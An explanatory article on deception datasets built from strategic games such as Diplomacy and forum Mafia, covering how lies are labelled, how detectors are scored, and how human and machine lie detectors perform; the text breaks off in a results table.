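# Deception datasets from strategic games and how far their lessons transfer

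## What deception datasets are and why some come from games

A deception dataset is a collection of statements, messages or longer texts, each labeled "truthful" or "deceptive". Researchers in psychology and computational linguistics use these datasets to train lie detectors, which are programs that guess a text's label, and to test how often the guesses are right. *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets* (Borgese, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) brings together 41 public datasets with 387,995 statements in total. The smallest has 62 statements and the largest has 108,688. Typical contents are hotel reviews, opinions on abortion, stories about the writer's past and phishing emails.

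A few deception datasets come from games. In the board game Diplomacy, the forum game Mafia and the television game Box of Lies, misleading others is part of how players win, so they lie without being told to. It is disputed whether a detector trained on these lies can recognise lies told elsewhere.

### Deceiving, lying and being wrong

To deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to believe something the deceiver thinks is false. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to mislead. These definitions follow the traditional ones in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). Philosophers dispute nearly every clause of them. For example, some think a frightened witness can lie without hoping that anyone will believe him. Still, the definitions are good enough for sorting datasets.

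An example from the same entry shows how someone can deceive without lying. John asks Mary, whom he is dating, whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. She isn't lying, because her answer is true and she believes it, but she gives it to make John believe something she knows is false. She has deceived him only if he falls for it, because deceiving, unlike lying, requires success. People who build datasets mostly ignore this requirement and mark a text as deceptive if its writer meant to mislead, whether or not anybody was fooled.

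Deception also differs from factual error. A politician who sincerely announces that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction is mistaken if there are none, but he hasn't lied. A lie can also turn out to be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tells his guards that a comrade is in a cemetery, believing he is hiding elsewhere, and the guards find him there. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) conclude that a program that checks claims against known facts does not necessarily detect lies, because accuracy and deceptive intent vary independently. On their account, even "the Earth revolves around the Sun" is deceptive when someone who believes otherwise says it to look informed.

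### Who can tell which texts are lies

Most language data can be labelled by paying a few people to read and mark the texts, but deception data can't, because readers can't reliably tell when someone is lying. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 24,483 judges and found that they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They recognised 61% of truths and 47% of lies. That gap reflects truth bias, the tendency to believe people whether or not they are telling the truth. *DecOp* (Capuozzo, Lauriola and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern with typed opinions, half of them false. Its judges were right about 58% of the time. American judges called 62.9% of the opinions truthful, and Italian judges 79.3%.

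Using language models to judge whether statements are deceptive doesn't obviously help. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) asked four models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash) to judge 700 statements, each time using the principles of one of seven theories of deception as guidance. The models were right 54.6% of the time, almost the same as people. Accuracy varied by at most about eight percentage points across theories, but the share of statements the models called truthful ranged from 32.2% to 88.1%. The choice of theory changed how suspicious the models were but did little for their ability to tell lies from truths, so labels from such models would mostly reflect how trusting they were.

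So the label has to come from somewhere other than a reader. The speaker can supply it, known facts can settle it, or an experimenter can fix it in advance, for example by instructing half the participants to lie. Borgese and colleagues class the labels in 22 of the 41 datasets in the Deception Archive as "clear but not verifiable", meaning that an experimenter assigned people to lie or be honest, but nobody can check the individual statements. Only seven allow an independent check of every statement. Another eleven rely on inference from outside evidence, some of it weak, and one is a mixture.

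Verifiable labels are also rare in the wider literature. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 289 reports from 25 years of research and found such labels in only 36 (12.46%). They estimate that detectors score 5.7 percentage points higher on assigned labels that can't be checked than on verifiable ones. They suggest this may be because an instruction to lie separates truth from deception more cleanly. Outside the laboratory, people often work a lie into a mostly true account, and even participants told to lie borrow from real memories when they invent.

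### Reviews, opinions and courtrooms

Fake reviews are the most common material in the field, used in 41.52% of the 289 reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed. The collection that researchers reuse most, which appears in 74 of those reports, pairs genuine hotel reviews from TripAdvisor with fake ones bought from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The genuine and fake reviews also differ in who wrote them, on which site and for what reason, so a detector can score well by learning to tell TripAdvisor customers from Mechanical Turk workers. Loconte and colleagues warn that this confound may inflate results.

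Opinions written to order avoid the problem, since the same people write both the true and the false ones. For the English half of DecOp, Capuozzo and colleagues paid American workers 25 cents to write at least four or five lines on each of five topics, including euthanasia and gay marriage. They asked for the workers' real opinions on some topics. On the others, they asked for a false opinion and told the workers to try to convince a hypothetical reader that it was real. That last instruction matters because, as Vrij (2026) points out in *Assessing lying about opinions*, someone who argues the opposite view on request isn't lying unless they pretend to hold it. The workers had no reason to lie beyond the instruction. They didn't choose to lie, lost nothing if they did it badly, and wrote for an employer who knew which opinions were false.

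People testifying in court have a lot at stake, but the standard collection of court testimony is small. It has 121 video clips, which average 28 seconds according to *SVC 2025* (2025), a paper on a lie-detection competition that used them. The labels come from the evidence and the verdict. A verdict concerns the charge, so it may be weak evidence of whether a particular half-minute of testimony was honest. Courts also make mistakes. *UNIDECOR* (Velutharambath and Klinger, 2023), a survey and merger of English deception datasets, lists among the videos' sources the website of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people.

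### The case for games

Loconte and colleagues describe a trade-off across deception datasets. Lies from real life are realistic, but researchers usually have to infer which texts are lies. Experiments provide more reliable labels, but the lies are less realistic.

Games seem to offer a way around this problem. A player who lies in Diplomacy chooses when to lie and what to say, because the lie may help them win. The other player knows this could happen and risks losing only a game. Few other settings seem to let researchers ethically observe people betraying each other for weeks. The players or the rules can also provide the labels that an outside reader can't.

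*Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (2025) states the argument most boldly. It presents a benchmark built on a hidden-role game, in which a secret minority misleads the majority, and claims that such a game offers "objective, verifiable ground truth for every statement". But in one set of the benchmark's recordings, 88.8% of players' accusations are labelled "neutral", neither true nor false. This is to be expected, because knowing the secret roles settles whether a remark like "I'm on your side" is true but not whether "you've been very quiet tonight" is, and a lot of what people say in these games is like the second remark.

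Three game datasets come up often. The Diplomacy dataset consists of messages between players, each labelled by the player who sent it. The Mafiascum dataset comes from an internet forum where people play Mafia, and its labels depend on the secret role that each writer drew. The Box of Lies dataset comes from a segment of an American talk show, and its labels depend on whether the object matches the guest's description. All three are in the Deception Archive and are still in use. For example, *SVC 2026* (2026) describes a 2026 competition in detecting deception on video, whose organisers included Box of Lies in the training material.

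### What a detector looks for

A cue is a measurable feature of language or behaviour that is supposedly more common in lies or in truths. Most of the cues that researchers count in text come from a few psychological theories. According to the cognitive load account, inventing a story and keeping it consistent is hard work, so liars should write less, in simpler sentences, with fewer words like "but" and "except" that draw distinctions. According to reality monitoring, someone who lived through an event can report more of what they saw and heard, and when, than someone making it up. The verifiability approach holds that liars avoid details that another person could check. Other researchers expect liars to say "I" less often, to distance themselves from the lie, or to leave things out and be vague. Each cue is weak on its own. Loconte and colleagues convert earlier pooled results into accuracies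 of 55.2% for computer-counted word cues and 59.7% for verifiable details. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, give two possible reasons why people detect lies so badly. People may attend to the wrong cues, or there may be few good cues to attend to. The second would also limit machines, since a program reading the same text has the same cues to work with. Much of this theory also fits games awkwardly, because it concerns accounts of past events, while a player who promises to help an ally next turn is stating an intention.

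### Scoring a detector when lies are rare

The obvious way to score a detector is accuracy, the share of all items it gets right. Accuracy misleads badly when one label is much more common than the other, as is normal in some game data. Velutharambath and Klinger put the Diplomacy dataset's lie share, the fraction of items labeled deceptive, at 5.1%. Suppose that 1,000 messages include 50 lies and that a detector flags 80 messages as lies.

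| | Flagged as a lie | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual lies | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Actual truths | 60 | 890 | 950 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The detector is right about 910 messages, so its accuracy is 91%, which is lower than the 95% a program would get by never flagging anything. Loconte and colleagues estimate that real detectors average 83.6% accuracy on datasets where the larger class makes up 90% of the items, so the typical detector would do better if it always gave the more common answer.

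Precision and recall ignore the 890 easy cases. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are lies, here 20 out of 80, or 25%. Recall is the share of lies that the detector caught, 20 out of 50, or 40%. Lie F1 combines them as a harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.25 \times 0.40}{0.25 + 0.40} \approx 0.31$$

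A detector that finds no lies gets a lie F1 of zero, however good its accuracy looks.

Lie F1 also depends on the share of lies in a dataset, which makes scores hard to compare across datasets. On 500 lies and 500 truths, the same imaginary detector would have a precision of 86% and a higher lie F1 of 0.55, even though it still catches 40% of lies and wrongly flags about 6% of truths. On a dataset where 80% of items are lies, a program that flags everything gets a lie F1 of 0.89.

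Two other measures don't require a cut-off between "lie" and "truthful". Most detectors give each item a score, with higher scores for more suspicious items. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random deceptive item gets a higher score than a random truthful one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The share of lies in a dataset doesn't affect AUROC, so it is the better measure for comparisons across datasets. But it doesn't show how many flags are false alarms. In the table above, three out of four flags are wrong even though only 6% of truths are wrongly flagged.

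Average precision accounts for that burden. To calculate it, researchers rank all the items from most to least suspicious. At each real lie, they work out what share of the items so far are lies, then take the mean of those shares. If a list contains two lies, in first and fourth place, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. Random guessing scores roughly the share of lies in the dataset, so an average precision of 0.15 is three times the guessing level when 5% of the messages are lies, but far below it when half of them are.

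## Diplomacy messages labelled by the players who sent them

### Why players need allies and turn on them

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each running one of the great powers of Europe on the eve of the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres. A player who holds more of them can field more armies and fleets, and a player who holds 18 wins the game outright. The game has no dice. When two units meet in a territory, the side with more units behind it wins, and ties go to the defender. Instead of moving, a unit can support a neighbouring unit, adding to its strength, and players can support each other's units as well as their own.

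All seven players start with about equal forces, so a player without support can't conquer much. Each turn therefore begins with negotiation, mostly in private messages between two players. Everybody then submits written orders, which take effect simultaneously, and players don't have to order what they promised. A trusting ally leaves the shared border thinly defended and sends units elsewhere, so their territory is often the easiest on the board to take. Several players can agree to share a victory, but winning alone carries more prestige.

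### Betrayals inferred from the moves

The first large study of lying in Diplomacy, *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015), had no labels, so the researchers used the players' orders to work out who had betrayed whom. They collected 249 games, with 145,000 messages, from two websites. They counted two players as friends if the players had supported each other at least twice in a row over at least three seasons (a season is one round of talks and moves). They counted a betrayal when a friendship ended in at least two hostile acts, such as invading the other's territory, and the betrayer was whoever attacked first.

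The *Diplomacy Betrayal Dataset* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) pairs each betrayal with a lasting friendship of similar length from a similar stage of a game. The released version has 250 of each. To protect the players' privacy, it contains only features of the messages, such as word counts and sentiment scores, in shuffled order.

Future betrayers wrote more positive sentences than players in lasting friendships did, and they used fewer planning words, such as "next" and "thereafter", than their victims. As the attack approached, betrayers became more positive but less polite, while victims became more polite. These differences were slight. A classifier that used them correctly told doomed friendships from lasting ones 57% of the time, compared with 52% by chance. A second classifier, applied only to doomed friendships, picked out the season just before the last friendly act with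 an F1 of 0.31. Such seasons made up 14% of the total, so flagging every season would have scored about 0.25.

Niculae and colleagues point out that the victims, many of them experienced players, missed what the classifier detected. That comparison is less impressive than it looks, because every victim was by definition still helping the betrayer. A player who expected an attack and struck first would count as the betrayer.

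A bigger problem is that moves don't reveal what players intended when they wrote a message. In one exchange, Germany offers Austria support for a march east, Austria replies that it sounds like a perfect plan, and Austria then invades Germany. Austria may have been lying, or it may have meant what it said and changed its mind later, since an online season lasts nine days on average. This method also can't find the many lies that never lead to an attack on a friend, such as a false rumour about a third player or an invented excuse for a late reply.

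### Labels collected before the message went out

Two of the same researchers helped build a dataset that fixes this. In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) had people play 12 games of Diplomacy and label their own messages. The players entered their moves on a Diplomacy website and negotiated on Discord, a chat service, through a bot that passed on each message only after the sender had marked it as truthful or as a lie. The recipient then marked whether they believed it. The games produced 17,289 messages.

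The players ranged from beginners to top-ranked competitors and had played more than 50 games on average. Peskov and colleagues told all of them that lying typically means saying what one knows to be false in an attempt to deceive the listener. Senders had to mark each message as either a lie or not a lie. If a message mixed truth and lies, they were asked to mark it as a lie, since the true part might serve to cover the false part. Peskov and colleagues also counted strategic omissions as deception. The label "lie" therefore covers more than statements the sender believes false, and "message meant to deceive" describes it better.

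Many of the messages marked as deceptive don't really report facts. In the sample conversation on the dataset's download page, *Diplomacy*, Russia greets Turkey as "Sultan" and proposes an alliance, then agrees to keep the Black Sea free of fleets. Russia marked both messages as deceptive, and Turkey believed both. A proposal can't be false in the way that a report can, but Russia was faking the intention to cooperate.

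With a label from each side, a message can have four outcomes:

| | Recipient believed it | Recipient suspected a lie |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender marked it truthful** | Straightforward | Cassandra |
| **Sender marked it a lie** | Deceived | Caught |

A truthful message that the recipient suspects is a lie is called "Cassandra", after the prophet in Greek myth who told the truth and was never believed. Most messages are straightforward. In the nine games that Peskov and colleagues set aside for training detectors, senders marked 591 of 13,132 messages as lies (4.5%) and recipients suspected 566. Although the totals are close, the messages recipients suspected were mostly not the ones senders had marked as lies.

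This dataset is valuable because senders label their messages before anyone knows what will happen. A sincere promise that is later broken is still labelled truthful, and a lie that has no effect is still labelled a lie. Each message also has its own label, so the data can record the occasional lies that most players tell during otherwise honest negotiation. Labels based on a player's secret role, like those in the Mafiascum data, can't do this.

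The labels still depend entirely on the player's word. They are also coarse, because each one covers a whole message, which may run to several paragraphs. Having to answer "is this a lie?" before every message may also change what people write, but nobody has compared these games with games played without the bot.

The recipients' labels are looser, because players sometimes jokingly marked messages as lies. In a conversation that Peskov and colleagues print in full, Germany apologises to Italy for a silence, saying it was away "brewing lagers". Italy replies that it will mark this as a lie, although it doesn't think Germany meant to deceive. Later Italy tells Germany "You are my favorite", and Germany says it has marked this as a lie because Italy's favourite is clearly Austria. Such marks don't affect the sender labels, but they add some noise to any measure of how well people spot lies.

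### What the $10 prize rewards

Players got at least $40 for finishing a game. The winner got another $24, or the survivors split it if they agreed to a draw. The player with the most successful lies got another $10. A lie was successful if the sender marked the message as a lie and the recipient believed it.

Peskov and colleagues kept the lie prize small compared with the rewards for finishing and winning, so that players wouldn't be tempted to mark everything as a lie. But Diplomacy usually ends in a draw among a handful of players. In the game they describe in most detail, five players split the reward for winning, which comes to $4.80 each. Italy also won the lie prize, which was worth more than twice its share.

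The prize gives players a reason to lie more. It counts lies regardless of what they achieve, so a lie about a busy weekend counts as much as one that wins a war. It could also affect the labelling, because the easiest way to produce a lie that people believe is to write something true and mark it as a lie. The researchers watched the games as they were played and found that nobody marked more than about 20% of messages as lies. This rules out false labelling on a large scale, but players could still have added a few false labels. According to a later count, the whole dataset contains 842 lies, about ten per player per game, so five false ones would raise a typical player's total by half.

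There is no evidence that anyone did this, and the prize may also have helped by encouraging players to admit lies they would otherwise have hidden, since people don't like to call their own words lies. Still, the 5% lie share is a poor estimate of how often people lie in ordinary Diplomacy. Recipients had less reason to be careful, because the bonuses Peskov and colleagues list include none for catching a lie.

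### How well players and programs caught the lies

Peskov and colleagues trained detectors on nine games, tuned them on one more and tested them on the remaining two. They compared the detectors by macro F1, the average of the F1 for lies and the F1 for truthful messages. A program that never flags a lie has an F1 of 0 for lies and nearly 1 for truthful messages, so its macro F1 is just under 0.5.

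| Detector | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Never flags a lie | 0.478 |
| Word lists from the 2015 betrayal study | 0.528 |
| All words, ignoring their order | 0.543 |
| LSTM reading one message | 0.538 |
| LSTM that also reads earlier messages | 0.558 |
| The same, plus the difference in points | 0.572 |
| Human recipients | 0.581 |

The best version of the LSTM, a neural network that processes words in sequence, also used the earlier messages in the conversation and the sender's lead over the recipient in supply centres. Adding BERT, an early pretrained language model, didn't improve it, probably because there was so little training data. Peskov and colleagues conclude that their model predicts lies nearly as well as human players do.

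That is true, but the players set a low bar. Their lie F1 was 0.225. The two test games had 207 lies among 2,475 messages, a lie share of 8.4%, so flagging every message would have scored 0.15. This is how the players and the best model did on the 207 lies:

| | Model caught it | Model missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player caught it** | 10 | 32 | 42 |
| **Player missed it** | 28 | 137 | 165 |
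| **Total** | 38 | 169 | 207 |

Players caught 20% of the lies and the model 18%. Two-thirds of the lies fooled both.

The same paper's claim that "humans spot 88.3% of lies" can't be right if players caught 42 out of 207. The figure appears to be the players' accuracy on all messages, true and false. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the players' precision at 0.252, which means that their 42 correct suspicions came with about 125 wrong ones. Adding the 165 missed lies gives about 290 mistakes in 2,475 messages, or 88.3% accuracy. Marking every message as true would have given 91.6% accuracy.

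The players and the model overlapped on ten lies, close to the eight or so expected if they had picked independently, so they seem to rely on different evidence. Together they caught 70 lies, a third of the total. Players could check a story with other people on the board, and one correctly disbelieved a message that began "Don't believe Turkey, I said nothing of the sort". The model had only a single conversation to work from, but it was misled less often by long apologies and promises of lasting friendship. It caught one lie that had fooled the recipient, in which the sender apologised for an earlier attack and proposed teaming up against France.

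All these numbers come from two games, with at most 14 players between them. Some people played in several games, so a detector may have learned a test player's habits during training. With so few liars, one unusual player could noticeably shift the results.

### Cues that belong to the game

Some of what the detectors learned would be useless outside Diplomacy, such as for judging hotel reviews. Half of the ten lies that both the player and the model caught contain the word "support", which Peskov and colleagues rarely found in the other lies. In Diplomacy, support is an order that a player can promise and then not give. Messages that mention Budapest or Sevastopol, which players often fight over, were more likely to be lies, while messages that mention Berlin, which is usually safer, were more likely to be truthful.

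The difference in points is also specific to the game, since few conversations have a running score. Adding it improved detection only slightly, raising macro F1 from 0.558 to 0.572 for the best LSTM, from 0.543 to 0.549 for the all-words detector, and by 0.001 for the word lists.

Other cues could plausibly work outside Diplomacy. Words used to stress sincerity, like "sincerely" and "frankly", were more common in lies. Casual words like "dude", and words for passing on news, like "fyi", were more common in truthful messages. But these cues come from the all-words detector, which was not much better than never flagging anything, so they are weak even within Diplomacy. Velutharambath and Klinger later tested how detectors trained on this dataset perform on other datasets.

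Only a minority of the lies here are false announcements of moves. Wongkamjan and colleagues sorted the dataset's 842 lies by keyword and put the 286 that contain a word such as "support", "attack" or "convoy" in a group called "deceptive moves". Small groups contain words such as "trust" (28), "sorry" (27) or "not sure" (24), and 459 fall under "other". (The groups add up to 824, so at least one figure is wrong.) The method is crude, because it files "I am a bit new at this stuff, sorry" under false excuses just for the word "sorry". Even so, about two-thirds of the lies contain none of the words for moves, and many would look ordinary in any chat, such as "I'm not sure yet. Lots to think about."

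### Later detectors on the same messages

Later work has made modest progress with the text alone. *PU-Lie* (Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) combined BERT's representation of each message with counts of pronouns and hedging words, a sentiment score and facts about the game. It kept BERT fixed and trained only 1,345 parameters, compared with more than a million in most of the models it was tested against.

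"PU" stands for positive-unlabelled learning, a method for data in which some items are known to be positive and the rest could be positive or negative. Kuwar and colleagues treat the marked lies as known positives and the other messages as a mixture of lies and truths, assuming that 5% of messages are lies. They justify this by saying that truth labels in Diplomacy are often missing or ambiguous. That doesn't fit the sender labels well, because the bot delivered only labelled messages. The method would make more sense if many senders had hidden their lies from the researchers, which is possible but unproven.

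Their macro F1 is 0.60, slightly above the 0.581 of the human recipients. They don't report an F1 for lies, but it must be at least 0.20, because the F1 for truthful messages can't exceed 1. If truthful messages scored about 0.94, as they did for the recipients, the lie F1 would be about 0.26. They also adjusted the cut-off between "lie" and "truthful" to best balance precision and recall, but don't say which messages they used. If they used the test messages, the score is somewhat inflated.

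In *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers*, Banerjee, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested large language models without training them on the dataset. They used the 915 messages in the conversations of one game's winner. GPT-3 listed the messages in each conversation that it classified as lies, with reasons. GPT-4 then criticised the list, without access to the correct labels, and revised it based on that criticism.

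This procedure achieved a lie F1 of about 0.30, compared with about 0.22 for GPT-4 answering directly. On the same messages, the human recipients scored 0.247 and the LSTM 0.318. The results were worse when Banerjee and colleagues replaced GPT-4's criticism with comments from three expert Diplomacy players.

However, the comparison with the recipients is unfair because the prompts included the orders that every country submitted at the end of the turn, which the recipients couldn't have known when they judged the messages. In one conversation, France tells England that Germany has talked of sending a fleet to the North Sea. GPT-4 correctly suspected a lie, citing the orders, which showed the fleet heading for Belgium.

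Seeing the orders also led to mistakes. One of the experts noted that GPT-3 treated a failed attempt to take a territory as proof of a lie, and treated players' mentions of lying to a third country as proof that they were lying in the current conversation. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models could do. A test of a current model would also have to account for the possibility that the messages and their labels, which have been public since 2020, are in its training data.

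### Judging the offer by its value in the game

Wongkamjan and colleagues instead used a program to estimate how good an offer is, since experienced players grow suspicious when one sounds too good to be true. The program was Cicero, a Diplomacy-playing system from Meta that combines a language model with strategic planning. Cicero includes a value function, which estimates how well each player will do from a given board position and set of moves. It learned these estimates through reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by playing and being rewarded for good results.

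The detector, called CTRL-D, first translates a message into a formal list of proposed moves. Suppose Austria tells Italy that Turkey is about to attack Serbia, and asks Italy to support the Austrian army there. Austria implies that its own army will stay put, but it plans to seize Trieste from Italy. CTRL-D calculates three differences in estimated value, where $u_i$ is the value for the recipient (Italy) and $u_j$ is the value for the sender (Austria). Moves with a hat are those in the offer, and moves without a hat are those the players would otherwise make.

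$$\text{bait} = u_i(\hat{a}_i, \hat{a}_j) - u_i(a_i, \hat{a}_j)$$

$$\text{switch} = u_i(\hat{a}_i, \hat{a}_j) - u_i(\hat{a}_i, a_j)$$

$$\text{edge} = u_j(\hat{a}_i, a_j) - u_j(a_i, a_j)$$

Bait is what Italy would gain by accepting the offer instead of attacking Vienna if Austria kept its word, here 0.054. Switch is what Italy would lose if it accepted and Austria attacked Trieste, here 0.102. Edge is what Austria would gain from Italy's acceptance if it already meant to attack, here 0.011. A small neural network uses these three numbers and BERT's representation of the message to estimate the probability that the message is a lie.

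Wongkamjan and colleagues trained the network on 1,844 messages from the Peskov data and tested it on 1,000 others, 80 of which were lies. For comparison, they also tested Llama 3.1, a small open language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They used one version to classify messages as deceptive or not directly, and another to check whether each message fitted the moves Cicero predicted the sender would make.

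| Detector | Precision | Recall | Lie F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, direct judgement | 0.095 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Llama 3.1, words against predicted moves | 0.147 | 0.065 | 0.090 |
| LSTM from 2020 | 0.263 | 0.171 | 0.207 |
| Human recipients | 0.252 | 0.203 | 0.225 |
| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 | 0.380 |

When Llama classified messages directly, it flagged 45.5% of them as deceptive and was right about as often as random flagging would have been. CTRL-D flagged only 20 messages, of which 19 were lies, and missed the other 61 lies.

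A precision of 95% is remarkable for this dataset, but it is based on only twenty flags, and by the usual statistical methods the true precision could be as low as 75%. The recipients' figures cover different messages, because they come from the two original test games. The original researchers set aside whole games for testing, whereas Wongkamjan and colleagues drew their test messages from those left over after choosing the training messages, so the same game, or even the same conversation, could appear in both sets. Their comparison also does not include a version of CTRL-D without bait, switch and edge, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from judging the offers and how much from the text.

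A second test used messages from 40,000 games on another website, some with Cicero among the players. CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of the messages in the sample, and human reviewers agreed with 72.7% of the flags. These games have no sender labels, so the reviewers compared players' promises with the orders they then gave. This method has the same problem as the 2015 study, since a broken promise may have been sincere when the player made it.

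The one false alarm in the first test was Germany's promise to Russia not to interfere with a manoeuvre. Germany kept the promise, although breaking it would have brought a short-term gain. Bait, switch and edge measure how much a player would gain from a betrayal, and an honest player can face the same temptation as a liar.

CTRL-D also can detect a lie only if the message proposes specific moves. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no proposal that could be put into formal terms, and the other 20 were translated incorrectly. Correcting the translations by hand raised recall from 0.238 to 0.300. On messages that explicitly propose moves, which are a minority even in Diplomacy, recall reached 0.413 and precision fell slightly to 0.868.

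The method also depends on Cicero's skill at Diplomacy. *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, a study of two dozen games between Cicero and people, found that Cicero consistently outplayed them but had trouble with deception and persuasion. That weakness matters little for CTRL-D, which uses Cicero to predict what the recipient would otherwise do and to estimate what moves are worth, not to write messages. Applying the method to another game would require a very strong player of that game.

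Ordinary conversation rarely comes with a complete list of the moves open to each side, an agreed score, or a program that has learned what each move is worth. None of these exists when someone says they were stuck in traffic, or when a stranger online offers a share in an inheritance. Wongkamjan and colleagues acknowledge that scams remain a challenge for this reason. They suggest trying Avalon next, a game in which players deceive each other through the teams they propose, but the method would still need a program that can estimate the value of each proposal.

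## Mafiascum players labelled by the role they were dealt

In Mafia, the rules assign some players to mislead the rest, and the moderator's record shows who they were. Researchers can therefore label games that ended years ago without asking the players anything, whereas in Diplomacy they asked players to label their own lies.

### How people play Mafia on a forum

Dmitry Davidoff designed Mafia, also called Werewolf, in the 1980s to model a conspiracy by an informed minority against an uninformed majority. Each player secretly draws a role. A few players are Mafia, who know their partners, and the rest are townsfolk, who know only their own role. By "day", everyone discusses who might be Mafia and votes to eliminate someone, whose role the moderator then reveals. By "night", the Mafia secretly choose another player to kill. The townsfolk win by eliminating all the Mafia, and the Mafia win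 by outlasting the townsfolk.

The game is much slower on Mafiascum, a forum that opened in 2002. A game day usually lasts two weeks, and players must post at least once every 48 hours. They argue in a public thread, while the Mafia plan their kills in private messages. When someone drops out, a new player takes over the role and has to read the whole game before joining in. A Mafia player therefore has to keep up a pretence in writing for weeks, among people who can reread every word, but has plenty of time to think before posting.

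### From posts to documents

*The Mafiascum Dataset* (de Ruiter and Kachergis, 2018) covers 685 games from the forum's archive of "Normal" games, which stick to a limited set of well-known roles. Each document contains everything one player wrote in one game, and is labelled deceptive if the player was Mafia and truthful otherwise. There are 9,676 documents, with an average length of 3,940 words, and about 23% are by Mafia players.

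De Ruiter and Kachergis removed posts that would have given away a player's role. After a deciding vote, hours may pass before the moderator reveals the eliminated player's role. Townsfolk usually talk freely during this gap, whereas Mafia players often go quiet to avoid exposing their partners. Once the last vote is in, many players openly say which side they were on. De Ruiter and Kachergis therefore removed everything after the final vote count. They also removed each player's last post in the game and everything that player wrote in the 24 hours before it. For an eliminated player, this second cut can remove the last day of argument before the vote, when a Mafia player under suspicion has the most reason to lie.

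They then dropped documents of fewer than 50 words and those written by Serial Killers, who belong to neither side. A few of the remaining documents mix several writers, because people could share an account until 2014.

### True remarks that count as deceptive

A role label describes the player and says nothing about any particular statement. The difference is easy to see in a game log printed by Yu, Tyshchuk and colleagues (2015), in *Detecting Deceptive Groups Using Conversations and Network Analysis*. The game is Killer, a version of Mafia in which a few of the good players are detectives, who know each other and can learn one player's role each night. Yu and colleagues treat the killers as deceivers and everyone else as truth-tellers. These statements all come from the first round:

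| Speaker | Statement | Accurate? | Role label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2, citizen | Is a detective | No | Truthful |
| Player 5, detective | Has verified that player 2 is a killer | No | Truthful |
| Player 14, detective | Is a citizen | No | Truthful |
| Player 7, killer | Player 4 may be a citizen | Yes | Deceptive |
| Player 12, killer | Is a citizen | No | Deceptive |

Player 2's claim was a bluff. Player 5, a real detective, must have known that player 2 wasn't one. The claim player 5 made in reply was also false, because no check could have shown a citizen to be a killer. Player 14 was presumably hiding from the killers. The group then voted out player 2, with four killers and five members of player 2's own side voting in favour.

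Forum players bluff like this too. In *The Pinocchio Problem*, an essay on when townsfolk should lie, the player Azrael recalls that Mafia players once followed the rule "lynch all liars". He lists townsfolk who have since claimed false roles, invented investigations or pretended that the Mafia couldn't kill them, often with disastrous results. De Ruiter and Kachergis don't estimate how common such bluffs are in their data.

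Role labels have a reasonable defence. Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero (2022) argue in *Putting the Con in Context* that a lie is a property of a statement, whereas deceptive intent is a property of the speaker, and that a deceptive speaker may say true things. A Mafia player who correctly accuses a partner in order to look innocent is telling the truth and still trying to mislead. Votes can mislead in the same way. According to an analysis by a Mafiascum member, cited by de Ruiter and Kachergis, Mafia players in beginners' games are just as likely as townsfolk to join a vote that eliminates a Mafia member.

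This defence works for whole documents, because someone who writes 4,000 words as a Mafia player has almost certainly tried to pass as an honest townsperson somewhere in them. It works much less well for single messages, many of which are greetings or remarks about when to vote. Some researchers still use role labels for single messages. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026), for example, defines everything a Mafia player says as a lie.

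Labelling each statement takes more work than labelling players by role. For *Development of a Chinese werewolf deception database* (Yang, You and colleagues, 2023), three coders watched videos of Werewolf games and marked each clip as a lie if the player's statement didn't fit their role. They ended up with 470 deceptive clips and 511 honest ones. The coders had to know every role and judge every clip, whereas Mafiascum's labels came with the archive.

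### What random roles make possible

Roles are assigned at random, which avoids the confound in the hotel reviews because Mafia and non-Mafia players shouldn't differ systematically in education, temperament or skill at the game. De Ruiter and Kachergis compare this with film reviews, where a program that seems to detect negative opinions may have learned the writing style of people who like to post negative reviews.

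The same people also play on both sides. The most active account appears in 57 games. A detector may learn that player's habits, but those habits don't reveal the player's role, because roles are drawn again for every game. Recognising a player can help in the Diplomacy data, because some players choose to lie more than others.

Random roles also mean that any consistent difference between the groups' writing comes from the role. But the role affects more than a player's honesty. Mafia players know which side everyone is on, have partners to protect and spend the nights planning with them. They may also enjoy the game less, which de Ruiter and Kachergis suggest is one reason they post less often. A detector could be responding to any of these differences, and someone who was keeping a secret without lying might write in much the same way.

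### How well a detector does

De Ruiter and Kachergis turned each document into numbers in two ways. They measured 20 hand-picked cues, such as sentence length, the share of words that are "but", and the number of posts per day. They also averaged the document's word vectors, which are lists of 300 numbers that are similar for words with similar uses. A logistic regression, a simple model that weights each number and adds up the results, estimated the probability that the writer was Mafia. They trained and tested the model on 20 random splits of the data.

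| Information used | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.5 | 0.23 |
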